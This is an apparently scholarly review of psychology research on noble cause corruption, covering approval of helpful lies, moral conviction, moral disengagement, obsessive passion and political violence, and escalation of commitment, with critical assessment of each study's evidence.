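A person who lies to help others may also expect them to approve. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, tested whether people approve of such lies, using a version of the sender-receiver game. If the sender told the truth, he would probably get $2 and the receiver nothing. If he lied, he would probably get $1.75 and the receiver $1. Participants read what one sender had done and rated his morality from 1 to 7. They gave the liar 5.03 and the truth-teller 4.30, although they rated the liar as much less honest.

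A second experiment separated the lie from the motive by adding a version in which the truth helped the receiver and the lie hurt him. Participants rated honest senders about a point higher than liars overall, and well-meaning senders a point and a half higher than selfish ones. A computer sometimes reversed the sender's message, but whether his choice had the effect he intended made no difference to the ratings. In a third experiment, participants rated the liar above the truth-teller when the lie helped the receiver, but below him when it helped nobody, whether or not the lie cost the sender money.

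All of these helpful lies benefited the person deceived. A doctor who gives a patient a falsely cheerful prognosis tells this kind of lie. The detective, however, deceives the jury to protect somebody else, and he harms the man he frames. Levine and Schweitzer's results therefore do not show that people would approve of him. Research on moral conviction addresses the separate question of whether people accept lies for a cause they share.

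People who approve of a particular lie can still distrust those who defend lying. In *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) ran six studies with 3,545 people. Participants judged a liar more harshly if that person had said lying is sometimes acceptable than if they had said it never is, even though few participants believed that lying is never acceptable. They took the stricter statement as a sign that the speaker would be more honest in future. So anyone who privately thinks a cause justifies some lies has a reason to say publicly that lying is never acceptable.

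### Employees who break rules for their employer

Management researchers study a workplace version of the same behavior, which they call unethical pro-organizational behavior. The term covers acts that are meant to help the employer but violate laws or widely shared standards of conduct, such as hiding a product's faults from customers. It includes noble cause corruption when an employee believes the employer serves a good cause, but it also covers acts by employees who simply like where they work.

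In 2010, Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell published the standard questionnaire on unethical behavior meant to help an employer. Employees rate how much they agree that they would, for example, misrepresent the truth to make their organization look good. The researchers expected the employees who identified most with their employer to be the most willing, but found this mainly among those who also believed strongly in returning favors.

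Later surveys have linked employees' willingness to break rules for their organization to inspiring leadership and to moral disengagement. In 2016, Mo Chen, Chao Chen and Oliver Sheldon reported that employees who identified strongly with their organization were more morally disengaged and more willing to break rules for it, and that the link was stronger when they saw their industry as highly competitive. If these findings are right, the loyal, admiring employees that companies most want may also be the most likely to lie for them, especially when a rival is close behind.

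Most of this evidence is correlational and comes from questionnaires about what people would do. People who admit they would lie might also be more open about the excuses they make, and that alone could produce the correlation. Helping an employer also helps employees keep their jobs and earn bonuses, so these studies, too, rarely separate devotion from self-interest.

### How far the results carry over

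The amounts in these experiments are small. Levine and Schweitzer's senders could earn $2 at most, and a win in the Hungarian game sent less than a euro to charity. Larger rewards have no consistent effect on lying. Leib and colleagues found that groups lied more for more money in games where they took turns, but not in the others. No experiment offers a benefit close to the one people have in mind when they lie to convict a murderer, let alone to prevent a catastrophe. In the nearest test, by Chua and colleagues, raising the charity's share from 10 to 90 percent did not clearly increase lying, but this is weak evidence because the participant's own share fell at the same time.

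Researchers usually make it impossible to detect who lied, because they want to know what people do when only their conscience restrains them. Gerlach and colleagues found less lying in experiments where researchers could trace each person's true result, which suggests that even a suspicion of being watched matters. A detective or a manager faces a real risk of exposure, which may deter him or lead him to tell further lies to avoid it. Experiments with private die rolls don't capture this kind of cover-up. They do have some bearing on behavior outside the laboratory, since Leib and colleagues cite several studies in which people who lied about die rolls also broke more everyday rules.

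In most of these experiments, the money gained by lying comes out of a research budget. Cheating outside the lab can do much more harm. Leib and colleagues cite an estimate that the excess pollution from Volkswagen's rigged cars in the United States would cause 59 early deaths. Even when the experiments include a human victim, that person loses only a little money, so we cannot learn from them how many people would still lie if it sent an innocent person to prison.

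## Moral conviction and the acceptance of illegitimate means

A detective who plants evidence usually needs someone else to tolerate it, such as a partner who saw him do it or a captain who suspects. Research on moral conviction is mostly about people like the partner and the captain, and it mostly supports the moral mandate effect, in which people judge a procedure by its outcome. There is far less evidence that people with strong convictions break rules themselves. Support for violence seems to be associated with a more specific kind of commitment, in which a person's self-worth depends on the cause.

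### Measuring moral conviction

Researchers measure moral conviction with questionnaires. A typical one names an issue, such as abortion, and asks how far a person's feelings about it are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions" and "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Researchers let respondents judge whether an issue is moral because people differ. One person may oppose abortion as a grave wrong and another because their church does, while a third supports it only as a backstop against an unwanted pregnancy. Views on AI probably vary in the same way.

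Skitka and colleagues warn against using certainty or importance as a substitute for moral conviction, because these sometimes predict the opposite of what conviction predicts. Many studies therefore measure attitude strength separately and check whether conviction still makes a difference among people whose attitudes are equally strong.

In three studies covering 21 issues, Scott Morgan and Linda Skitka found that people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to see their position as objectively true (*r* = 0.50) and as valid in every time and culture (*r* = 0.44). *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) compares the feeling to knowing that 2 + 2 = 4. Somebody who feels that way thinks a court that rules against them got the answer wrong, rather than that it weighed the arguments differently.

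### The trial experiments

In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, Skitka and Houston (2001) tested how much people care about fair procedure when they already know the right result. They first asked 61 students what justice requires. The students agreed strongly that the guilty must be convicted and the innocent acquitted, with average ratings above 7 out of 9. They were neutral, with an average of 5.08, about tolerating some guilty people going free for lack of proof.

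Another 136 students read a mock newspaper report of a double murder. A detective is convinced that he has the killer and needs a search warrant, but his only lead is a tip from an informer he doesn't know. In one version he admits this to the magistrate, who grants the warrant anyway, and the trial judge later excludes the evidence. In the other he lies to the magistrate that the informer has been a reliable source for many years, and the jury sees the evidence. That lie is a clear example of noble cause corruption. The verdict also varied between reports, as did what readers knew about the suspect. Either he had bragged to friends about the murders, or somebody else had, or people who knew the case disagreed about his guilt.

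When the students knew whether the suspect was guilty, their fairness ratings depended on whether the verdict was correct, and the detective's lie made no detectable difference. When guilt was unclear, they rated the verdict as fairer if the detective had been honest (1.04 against −0.41, on a scale from −4 to 4), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

In a second experiment, with 123 students, Skitka and Houston replaced the lie with a killing. Either a court convicted the suspect after a proper trial and the state executed him, or a victim's father shot him dead on his way into the courthouse. Students who knew that the suspect was guilty rated his death about equally fair in both cases, and those who knew he was innocent rated it about equally unfair. Students rated the execution fairer than the shooting only when his guilt was unclear (0.35 against −1.29).

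These results are less alarming than they sound. Only about 20 students read each version of the second story, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference for the trial. The questions about fairness also asked whether the suspect deserved what happened to him, and a person can consistently believe that a murderer deserved to die and that the father had no right to shoot him. The students did rate the trial as a fairer procedure than the shooting. In the earlier experiment, the detective's lie lowered students' rating of the investigation and trial by about a point and a half, but it did not change their view of the result.

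However, students rated the investigation and trial as less fair when the trial freed a guilty man or convicted an innocent one, even if everyone had followed the rules.

Surveys about real controversies produced similar results in broader samples. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen followed a random national sample of Americans through the case of Elián González, a five-year-old Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami refused to return him to his father until federal agents seized him in a raid. The best predictor of whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly was how strong a moral stand they had taken weeks earlier on where the boy should live. Their view before the raid of how fairly the government was handling the case did not significantly improve the prediction. When the Supreme Court ruled on assisted suicide in 2006, people's convictions about the issue were likewise a better predictor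 of whether they accepted the decision than their earlier opinion of the Court.

### Anger or motivated reasoning?

Mullen and Skitka compared three explanations of the moral mandate effect in *Exploring the psychological underpinnings of the moral mandate effect* (2006). People who dislike a verdict may look for flaws in the trial (motivated reasoning), or they may favor whichever side shares their views (group loyalty). Or the verdict may make them angry, and the anger may lower their opinion of everything connected with it. Two studies supported the anger explanation.

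Anger can account for people who condemn a fair trial because it let a killer go, but it doesn't explain the silence of the detective's partner. He has no such reason to be angry, since the planted glove gets the verdict he wanted. He may not look closely at a procedure that has given him the right answer. Skitka and Houston suggest that people have little motive to do so, but they did not test this.

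### Lies for a shared cause

In 2012 the performer Mike Daisey said on the radio show *This American Life* that he had seen armed guards and workers as young as 12 at a Chinese factory that made Apple products. The producers later discovered that he had made up several details of his account. Daisey would not admit to lying and maintained that the account was justified because it made people care about the workers.

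According to Science Trends' *Transgressive Advocacy*, this case inspired an experiment by Mueller and Skitka (2017), in *Liars, Damned Liars, and Zealots*. Participants read a monologue that they believed had aired on public radio, in favor of federal funding for Planned Parenthood, a reproductive health care provider. The researchers then told a random subset that fact-checkers had found the monologue true, and told the rest that it was false. Everyone rated how justified the speaker was in delivering it.

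Participants on both sides valued honesty. But among those who shared the speaker's position, people who held it as a moral conviction were more accepting of the lie than people without much conviction. Opponents of the funding condemned the speaker whether the monologue was true or not. The speaker misled listeners for the sake of other people, which is closer to noble cause corruption than the lies in Levine and Schweitzer's experiments, where the person deceived benefited.

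This tolerance may have a limit. Skitka told UIC Today, in *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, that people are comparatively tolerant of lying for a moral end but are not comfortable excusing "heinous crimes" committed for one. The experiment involved only a lie, so it could not show where tolerance ends. The courthouse shooting does not contradict her, because those students judged whether the dead man got what he deserved, not whether to excuse the father. Skitka and colleagues write in their review of the field that people tolerate nearly any means, including violence, that achieves the end they think right, but these experiments do not support so broad a claim.

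### Conviction, passion and violence

Most people with strong moral convictions express them lawfully, and they are more likely than others to vote, volunteer and protest. *Social movements and collective behavior* (da Costa, Páez and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 36 studies with 24,708 people, in which moral conviction or a sense of moral obligation correlated at 0.36 with taking part in protests or intending to.

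Psychologists distinguish obsessive from harmonious passion for a cause. People with obsessive passion cannot control the urge to work for the cause, and their self-worth depends on it. Those with harmonious passion may care just as much but can put the cause aside for family or other work. Bélanger, Snook and colleagues (2026), in *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism*, cite a meta-analysis in which obsessive passion correlated at 0.50 with violent political intentions, making it one of the strongest known risk factors. They suggest that obsession crowds out competing goals such as compassion or obeying the law, which makes more methods seem acceptable, and that obsessive people take an insult to the cause personally because their self-worth is fragile.

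The correlations of 0.36 and 0.50 are not directly comparable, because one concerns protest and the other violence. They also do not show that obsession matters more than moral conviction. Testing that would require measuring both in the same people.

In six studies of Americans recruited online, Bélanger and colleagues tested whether people obsessed with a cause come to identify with villains. Participants looked at pictures of a hero and a villain and rated how much they identified with each, from 1 to 4. They also rated their support for political violence, from 1 to 7.

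| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 Democrats, 232 Republicans | Gave out questionnaires | Obsessive passion went with identifying with villains and with support for violence (*r* = 0.35 and 0.50) |
| 2 | 315 environmentalists | Had people write about a time when they could not control their urge to get involved, or when involvement fitted well with the rest of their life | The first group identified slightly more with villains; support for violence did not reliably differ |
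| 3 | 179 Black Lives Matter supporters | Had people write a story in which they harm someone and seem truly evil, or in which they have lunch | Average support for violence was 2.19 after the evil story and 1.77 after the lunch story |
| 4 | 277 Muslims | Gave out questionnaires | Obsessive people saw the villain as warmer, and supported violence more (*r* = 0.47) |
| 5 | 294 Republicans | Repeated study 4 with a plan registered in advance | Similar, but with weaker links (*r* = 0.35 for obsession and violence) |
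| 6 | 236 environmentalists | Gave out questionnaires | People who identified with villains saw villains' acts as more justified and heroes' acts as more harmful |

Bélanger and colleagues think that obsessive people come to believe that those whom society calls villains are in the right, rather than seeing themselves as evil. They call this moral inversion and distinguish it from moral disengagement.

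Obsession correlated with support for violence in every sample where the researchers measured both, across very different causes. The evidence that obsession causes support for violence is much weaker. Only study 2 tried to make one group more obsessive, through a writing exercise, and the researchers did not check whether the exercise had worked. Average support for violence was 1.56 in that group and 1.40 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. In study 3, imagining hurting somebody might have made violence easier to endorse for reasons unrelated to any cause.

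Harmonious passion also correlated with support for violence in some samples. The correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 across the five questionnaire samples and was statistically significant in three of them. This may be because many people have some of both kinds of passion. Support for violence was rare in most samples. In study 1 the average was 1.29 on a scale that starts at 1, so nearly everyone rejected violence outright.

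Beliefs about tactics also matter. In *'Nothing to lose or a world to win'*, Uysal, Drury and Acar (2025) surveyed 3,833 people in Germany, Turkey and the United Kingdom about confrontational protest, meaning protest that involves clashes with the police or a serious risk of arrest. Those drawn to it tended to think that it works and that violence by protesters can be legitimate, but they were not especially likely to think that peaceful methods had failed. These results are also correlational, but they suggest that someone fully convinced of a cause may still obey the law because they expect a crime to set it back.

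### From approval to conduct

Nearly all of this research measures what people think of someone else's act, or what they would support in principle. The detective's partner might keep quiet about the planted glove but never plant evidence himself. *Moral spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) is one of the few studies that measured how people behaved.

They had students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late-term abortion, then asked them to return the pens they had borrowed. Each pen had a number visible only under ultraviolet light. When the court convicted the doctor, 25 percent of students with a strong moral conviction in favor of legal abortion kept the pen, compared with 4 percent of those without a strong moral conviction on the issue. When the court acquitted him, the figures were 0 and 15 percent. Anger did not predict who kept a pen, although it had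 explained people's judgments of fairness in Mullen's earlier work with Skitka.

The difference in percentages is large, but it comes from a very small sample. Only 40 students read about a guilty verdict and had usable data. The reported figures imply that 3 of the 12 with a moral conviction kept the pen, compared with 1 of the 28 without. If one of those 3 had returned it, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

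In a second experiment, Mullen and Nadler asked 108 people to flip a coin and report the result. Tails gave them a chance to earn extra money. Of those who had just written about somebody's immoral act, 76 percent reported tails, compared with 63 percent of those who had written about a frustrating task and about 61 percent of those who had described a typical Tuesday. Only the first figure was reliably above 50 percent, but the groups were so small that the differences between them could be due to chance.

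Even if both results hold up, they are not evidence of noble cause corruption, because keeping a pen does nothing to advance abortion rights. Mullen and Nadler suggest that a verdict people find immoral weakens their respect for rules in general, which would predict petty, scattered misconduct after a defeat rather than planned deception to secure a victory. An experiment on noble cause corruption would have to measure people's convictions and then let them cheat for the cause they care about. The charity experiments let people cheat for a cause but did not measure their convictions.

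Even in the experiments, the evidence about moral conviction is correlational. Researchers can randomly assign which verdict people read about, but they cannot easily give someone a moral conviction, so differences in temperament or politics could explain why some people excuse a lie.

### Convictions that restrain

The same independence from rules and authority can also stop wrongdoing. Novak and Skitka describe an experiment in which students gave their views on torturing suspected terrorists and, at least a day later, joined an online discussion where everyone else appeared to disagree with them. Students with stronger moral conviction were less likely to give in to the majority, even after the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength. Soldiers who refuse unlawful orders and employees who report their superiors need that kind of stubbornness. But conviction presumably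 makes people who are sure that torture is right just as stubborn.

In Novak and Skitka's own three studies, with 984 people in the United States and India, people with stronger convictions were more likely to say that their view on an issue reflected who they were as individuals. Saying that it reflected their membership of a group was not separately linked to stronger conviction. If that is right, conviction about a cause is quite different from the loyalty to an employer that researchers have linked to breaking rules on its behalf. People recruited for their convictions may be willing to bend rules for an organization's mission, but they may also be the first to expose the organization when they think it has betrayed that mission.

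## Moral disengagement and the justification of harm

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement tries to explain how people who believe strongly in a cause, but think it wrong to lie, steal or hurt others for it, can do so anyway without feeling guilty. People who accept the excuses he described misbehave more at work, according to their own reports and their colleagues'. But most of that misconduct serves no cause, and it is unclear whether the excuses lead to the wrongdoing or follow it. Critics also argue that Bandura misunderstood many people who do harm for a cause, because they see the harm as a duty and don't need an excuse.

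### The eight mechanisms

In Bandura's theory, people hold back from wrongdoing largely because they expect to condemn themselves for it. An excuse can prevent that self-condemnation by changing how they see the act, their own part in it, its effects or its victims. The table applies the theory's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement to an animal rights activist who helps burn down a laboratory.

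| Mechanism | How it works | What the activist might tell herself | Does it need a good cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the harm as serving a worthy purpose | "This fire will save thousands of animals." | Yes |
| Euphemistic labeling | Gives the act a milder name | "We're decommissioning the building." | No |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the act beside something worse | "A burnt building is nothing compared with what they do inside it." | No, but a cause often supplies the comparison |
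| Displacement of responsibility | Makes somebody in authority responsible | "Our leader chose the target and told me to do it." | No |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads responsibility across a group | "Six of us did this, and I only drove the van." | No |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm | "They're insured, so nobody really loses anything." | No |
| Dehumanization | Denies that the victims have human qualities | "People who cut up monkeys are monsters." | No, but a cause often supplies an enemy |
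| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims or the circumstances | "They ignored our letters and left us no choice." | No, but a cause often supplies a grievance |

Of the mechanisms of moral disengagement, only moral justification strictly needs a good cause. An embezzler with no cause could call his thefts loans and tell himself that a rich company won't miss the money.

Some of the best experimental evidence concerns mechanisms that don't require belief in a good cause. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, volunteers supervised teams of problem solvers and punished poor performance with what they believed were electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility as a group, and when they had heard the team described as animal-like. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, fewer people followed orders to hurt someone when they could see and hear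 him suffer. Moral justification is the mechanism closest to noble cause corruption, but in his 1999 review Bandura offers less experimental support for it than for any other mechanism. He relies mainly on history, especially on how armies turn ordinary people into soldiers by presenting killing as moral.

Bandura also distrusts the calculations people use to justify violence for a cause. They judge that peaceful methods won't work and that their violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. These judgments depend on uncertain predictions, and he warns that people who already prefer a violent option tend to overestimate the threat.

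In organizations, people can displace responsibility onto superiors who never gave an explicit order. Bandura describes officials who encourage wrongdoing indirectly and avoid asking questions that might turn up incriminating answers. Their subordinates can feel they were only doing their duty, and the officials can say they didn't know. Fida (2024) argues in *The suspension of morality in organisations* that individual excuses are only part of the explanation when members of an organization act together for its goals and at its customers' expense. One of Fida's examples is Facebook's tracking of logged-out users, which led to a lawsuit that the company settled for $90 million in 2022.

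### Measuring the tendency at work

Researchers usually treat moral disengagement as a lasting tendency that is stronger in some people than in others. In *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012) cut 74 statements down to a questionnaire of eight, one for each mechanism. One is that taking credit for other people's ideas is no big deal, and another is that people who get mistreated have usually brought it on themselves. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and their score is the average.

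Moore and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted misconduct. Among American students, scores correlated at 0.31 with the lying, cheating and stealing they reported a month later. In a class exercise, business students imagined that their boss at a bank had told them to fax misleading information to a client. Eighteen percent said they would send it, and saying so correlated at 0.23 with their scores. The correlations were strongest in a study of 141 employees whose supervisors and coworkers rated how often they did things like falsifying receipts or taking company property. Employees' scores correlated at 0.47 with their supervisors' ratings and at 0.52 with their coworkers' ratings.

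In the employee study, other people reported the misconduct, so differences in the employees' candor cannot alone explain the link. However, the employees chose which coworker to invite, and the sample was small. The questionnaire also overlaps with older measures. In the study of students' lying, cheating and stealing, it explained only 3 percent of the variation beyond what empathy, Machiavellianism and a few other traits explained.

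The questionnaire has a more serious limitation for studying noble cause corruption. A longer, 24-statement version includes "Playing dirty is sometimes necessary in order to achieve noble ends", but the eight-statement version leaves it out. The only moral justification left is spreading rumors to defend people you care about. Most of the misconduct in the employee study, such as damaging property or drinking at work, served no cause. A high score therefore shows that someone makes excuses easily, but not that they would lie for a mission.

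### What the meta-analyses found

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) pooled research on moral disengagement at work. People who disengaged more committed more misconduct, and disengagement helped predict outcomes even after the researchers accounted for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The details mostly fit Bandura's theory. More disengaged people were less likely to notice that a decision had a moral side, judged wrongdoing less severely and expected to feel less guilt, and these differences helped explain their misconduct.

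After misconduct, however, people who were more morally disengaged reported more guilt and shame. Their excuses may let them act but stop working afterwards. Alternatively, they may have more to feel guilty about.

Two other meta-analyses examined wrongdoing meant to help an employer, and their findings are hard to reconcile. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) found that such wrongdoing had an average correlation of 0.33 with measures linked to self-interest, but only 0.09 with measures linked to helping others or the organization. This suggests that an employee who claims to have lied for the company may well have done it for personal gain, such as a bonus.

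The more recent *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour* covers 410 studies with 140,808 people and gives loyalty a larger role. Identifying with the organization explained wrongdoing better than moral disengagement did among employees who were attracted to the organization, while disengagement was the better explanation among those who felt pressure from it. This analysis is also correlational, but if it is right, devoted employees may need excuses less than people who feel pushed into wrongdoing.

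### Do the excuses come first?

Bandura expects excuses and wrongdoing to reinforce each other. Someone who excuses and commits a small wrong then finds the next wrong easier to tolerate. He describes a prison guard who strapped down prisoners' legs at 126 executions. At first the guard thought about it when he got home, but eventually it was "just another job". Bandura says terrorists also tend to start by trying to change particular policies, and turn to violence gradually after failures and clashes with the police.

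Paciello, Fida and colleagues (2022), in *Withstanding Moral Disengagement*, surveyed the same Italian employees three times to find out whether misconduct or excuses for it came first. The misconduct ranged from falsely calling in sick to bullying. Employees who misbehaved more made more excuses later, and the reverse was also true. This cycle was weaker among employees confident they could learn from their moral failures and resist temptation.

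Studies of adolescents give mixed evidence on whether moral disengagement leads to wrongdoing. In *Disengaging from Evil*, antisocial behavior predicted boys' later moral disengagement, but disengagement did not predict later antisocial behavior. *Bullying Perpetration, Moral Disengagement and Need for Popularity* (Romera, Ortega-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,017 Spanish adolescents up to four times over 18 months. Students who were more morally disengaged than their classmates later bullied more. But that could be because some students are consistently more prone to both, so the study also looked at how each student changed over time. In that analysis, a desire for popularity predicted both later disengagement and later bullying, so it may have led to both.

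The experimental evidence also varies in quality. Shu, Gino and Bazerman reported in 2011 that people disengage morally after cheating, but Gino's record makes it unwise to rely on that result alone. Welsh and colleagues reported in 2015 that disengagement helps explain how people slide from small wrongs to larger ones.

Tillman, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, propose that excuses first make a harmful act possible, then help people cope with guilt and shame when they learn what harm they have done. This is only a theory, but it would fit both the cycle among the Italian employees and the guilt that Ogunfowora and colleagues found after misconduct. On this view, the detective might plant the glove on impulse and work out his reasons later, and those reasons would make it easier to plant evidence in the next case.

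### Is morality switched off, or is it the motive?

Bandura's critics argue that many violent people don't have to overcome a moral standard against the harm they do, because their morality calls for the violence. Alan Fiske and Tage Rai made this case in *Virtuous Violence* (2014). A man who kills to avenge his brother, for example, may be following his moral code, and might feel ashamed if he let the killer live.

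Bandura and his critics are closer than this suggests. He accepts that a high moral purpose can make people proud of destructive acts. He also writes that some people would lose respect for themselves if they failed to act on their convictions, but he says this only about humane acts. His example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who put his aircraft between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers during the My Lai massacre. The critics could reply that the avenger feels the same kind of obligation, but toward a different end.

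Bandura and his critics still disagree about whether the wrongdoer could feel guilty about the harm. If Bandura is right about the detective, a colleague might bring back his guilt by calling the glove fabricated evidence and describing what prison would do to an innocent man. If the critics are right, the detective would feel guilty about letting a killer go free, and a lecture on ethics might even strengthen his resolve. The guilt that people feel after workplace misconduct favors Bandura, but few people think they have a duty to falsify receipts, so this evidence may not apply to someone who believes the wrongdoing is a duty.

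### An experiment on lynching

In *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence. Evidence From Lynching in Mexico*, Nussio (2023) found some support for both accounts in a representative survey of 2,183 Mexico City residents. Crowds in Mexico sometimes beat suspected thieves. People there call this lynching, although most victims survive. Interviewers described a scenario in which a thief robs a woman at knifepoint, a passer-by disarms him, and a crowd gathers to insult and "punish" him. Seventy-one percent of respondents agreed with the crowd, and about 10 percent said they had taken part in something similar.

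A random half of respondents first answered 38 questions about their moral beliefs, such as whether it is important to respect authority and whether killing is always wrong. The other half answered them after the questions about lynching. The interviewers did not suggest any answers. Answering the moral questions first reduced people's average willingness to join a lynching crowd from 2.42 to 2.15 on a four-point scale. It also raised the share who mainly felt compassion or similar emotions for the thief from 13.7 to 20.6 percent. These results fit Bandura's view that morality restrains violence when people have it in mind.

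The moral questions might simply have led people to give answers that sounded better. Nussio checked whether people also became less willing to admit having joined a lynching, and they did not. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because so few people in either group admitted it that a small drop would be hard to detect.

The evidence for the critics comes from differences in people's values. Nussio compared how much respondents cared about loyalty, authority and purity with how much they cared about fairness and avoiding harm. Those who leaned more toward the first set were more willing to join in, by 0.27 points on the four-point scale for each point of difference. But he could not randomly assign people's values, and the link with actual participation was statistically uncertain. People with these group-oriented values were also somewhat more willing to call the police on the crowd,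 perhaps because those values include respect for authority.

The moral questions reduced support for lynching whether people's group-oriented values were strong or weak. This is evidence against the idea that reminders of ethics fail whenever people have moral reasons for violence. However, valuing loyalty is different from believing that a particular thief deserves a beating and that you have a duty to help beat him. Nussio did not measure moral conviction about lynching itself, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a reminder would work on the people most convinced that lynching is right. The experiment also measured only what people said a few minutes later, so it may not predict what they would do in an angry crowd.

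The dispute matters in practice because reminders of ethics should help people who have lost sight of their own standards, but may do nothing for people who are already acting on those standards. Causes that aim to save lives are particularly difficult because concern about harm can be a reason for or against wrongdoing. A detective who is reminded that hurting people is wrong may think first of the killer's next victim. Bandura's work suggests reminding him specifically about the person he is about to frame. In the 1975 experiment, supervisors stayed lenient toward teams described in human terms, even when punishment was improving the teams' performance. But those supervisors were not serving a cause and did not believe anyone would die if they held back.

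## Doubling down on failing ventures with a moral purpose

Experiments on escalation of commitment suggest that people find it hardest to admit a plan is not working when they chose it themselves, and one paper found that a charitable aim makes this even harder. These experiments measured whether people persist, not whether they lie to do so. But persistence can turn into fraud, as it did at Bitwise Industries, whose founders falsified documents for more than a year to keep the company alive.

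### Staw's experiment

In 1976 the management researcher Barry Staw asked 240 business students to imagine managing a company's finances. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, and the rest read that someone else had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either improved or declined. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

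Students who had chosen a division and then seen it decline gave it an average of about $13 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Responsibility and bad results increased funding substantially only when they occurred together.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two attempts to replicate this experiment, one from 2021 that failed and one from 2022 with mixed results. The broader literature on escalation is more favorable. In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled decades of research and found that people escalated more when they had made the original decision, had already spent a lot of money or time, were close to finishing, or felt that failure would threaten their self-image. As with licensing, unpublished null results may have inflated these estimates.

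### Competing explanations

Staw's own explanation was self-justification. People want to show themselves and others that their choice was sensible, and cutting off the money would mean admitting that it wasn't. A manager who inherits a failing project should therefore find it easier to stop than the person who started it would.

Another explanation is that people hate to waste sunk costs, meaning whatever has already been spent. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether a company should spend $1 million on a plane that radar could not detect, although a rival had just brought out a better one. 85 percent said yes when the company had already spent $9 million and the plane was 90 percent complete, compared with 17 percent when the work had not started. A new manager could be just as reluctant to waste money a predecessor had spent.

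Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory suggests a third explanation. To avoid a sure loss, people often take risks they would not take for a gain. Stopping a failing project makes its loss certain, while continuing offers some chance of breaking even. A new manager would avoid this mistake only by not treating the earlier spending as a loss to win back.

Handing the decision to someone new should therefore help most if self-justification is the main cause. But Staw's result might not involve self-justification. His students presumably chose a division because they thought it was the better one, and some may still have thought so after five bad years. In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported that such preferences, rather than responsibility itself, explained the effect.

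### When persisting is reasonable

Persisting after a setback is often the right decision. Suppose a charity has spent $8 million developing a vaccine. Finishing would cost $3 million more and has a 40 percent chance of producing benefits worth $10 million. The expected benefit is $4 million, so the charity should continue, and the same would be true if it had already spent $80 million. If a disappointing trial lowers the chance to 20 percent, the expected benefit falls to $2 million and the charity should stop. Escalation is a mistake when people count the money already spent or refuse to lower their estimate of the chance of success.

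This calculation restrains people much less when the stakes are very high. If the vaccine's benefits were worth $10 billion, even a 1 percent chance of success would be worth $100 million, and hardly any bad news would justify stopping. The arithmetic is correct if the estimates are, but the people making them are usually the ones who most want to continue. They may also forget to subtract the harm the project could do, which matters for AI companies that keep building systems they call dangerous.

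### Projects meant to help others

In 2014 Rebecca Schaumberg and Scott Wiltermuth found that people who wanted to see themselves as moral put more into a failing initiative when it was supposed to help others.

Self-image is a plausible explanation. Someone who closes a failing line of shoes has to admit to poor business judgment, but someone who closes a failing program for homeless children may feel that they are abandoning the children. They can avoid that feeling by continuing to fund the program, even if the money would help more children elsewhere.

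This danger comes from needing to feel good about oneself, whereas moral licensing comes from already feeling that way. If Schaumberg and Wiltermuth are right, people should find it easier to abandon a failing project when they have other reasons to think well of themselves, and hardest when their sense of being a good person depends on that project alone.

The finding comes from one paper, whose participants had far less invested than a founder who has spent ten years on a project. It also concerns persistence, not misconduct. There is little field evidence on whether charities and social enterprises escalate more than ordinary businesses, and it would be hard to interpret, because a charity may keep a useless program going simply because donors like it or nobody measures the results. People usually accept free help even when it isn't what they want, so a charity may not see demand fall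 the way a business with an unpopular product would.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

The best-known evidence that failure can strengthen belief comes from a religious group. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had observers secretly join the group. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they wrote that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the believers decided their faith had saved the world. The group, which had avoided publicity, then began calling newspapers and looking for converts.

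Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people who hold conflicting beliefs feel discomfort and try to reduce it. The believers had given up jobs and possessions for the prophecy, so admitting it was false would have been painful, and winning converts would make it easier to keep believing. Staw's idea of self-justification draws on the same theory.

In 2025 Thomas Kelly published a critique based on newly available archival records. According to Kelly, the group had sought converts well before the prophecy failed. Afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and its recruiting ended. Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered heavily. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted to bringing on some of the climactic events. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers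 knew it.

Even without Kelly's critique, the book would be weak evidence for a general rule, because it describes one small group that included several paid observers. A 1962 study of another group, whose members spent 42 days in shelters waiting for a nuclear war that didn't come, found that they kept their faith but did not try to convert others. Some people do keep believing after a failed prophecy, and Martin spent decades as a spiritual medium under the name Sister Thedra. But the book should no longer be used to predict that people who expect a catastrophe will become more fervent if it doesn't happen.

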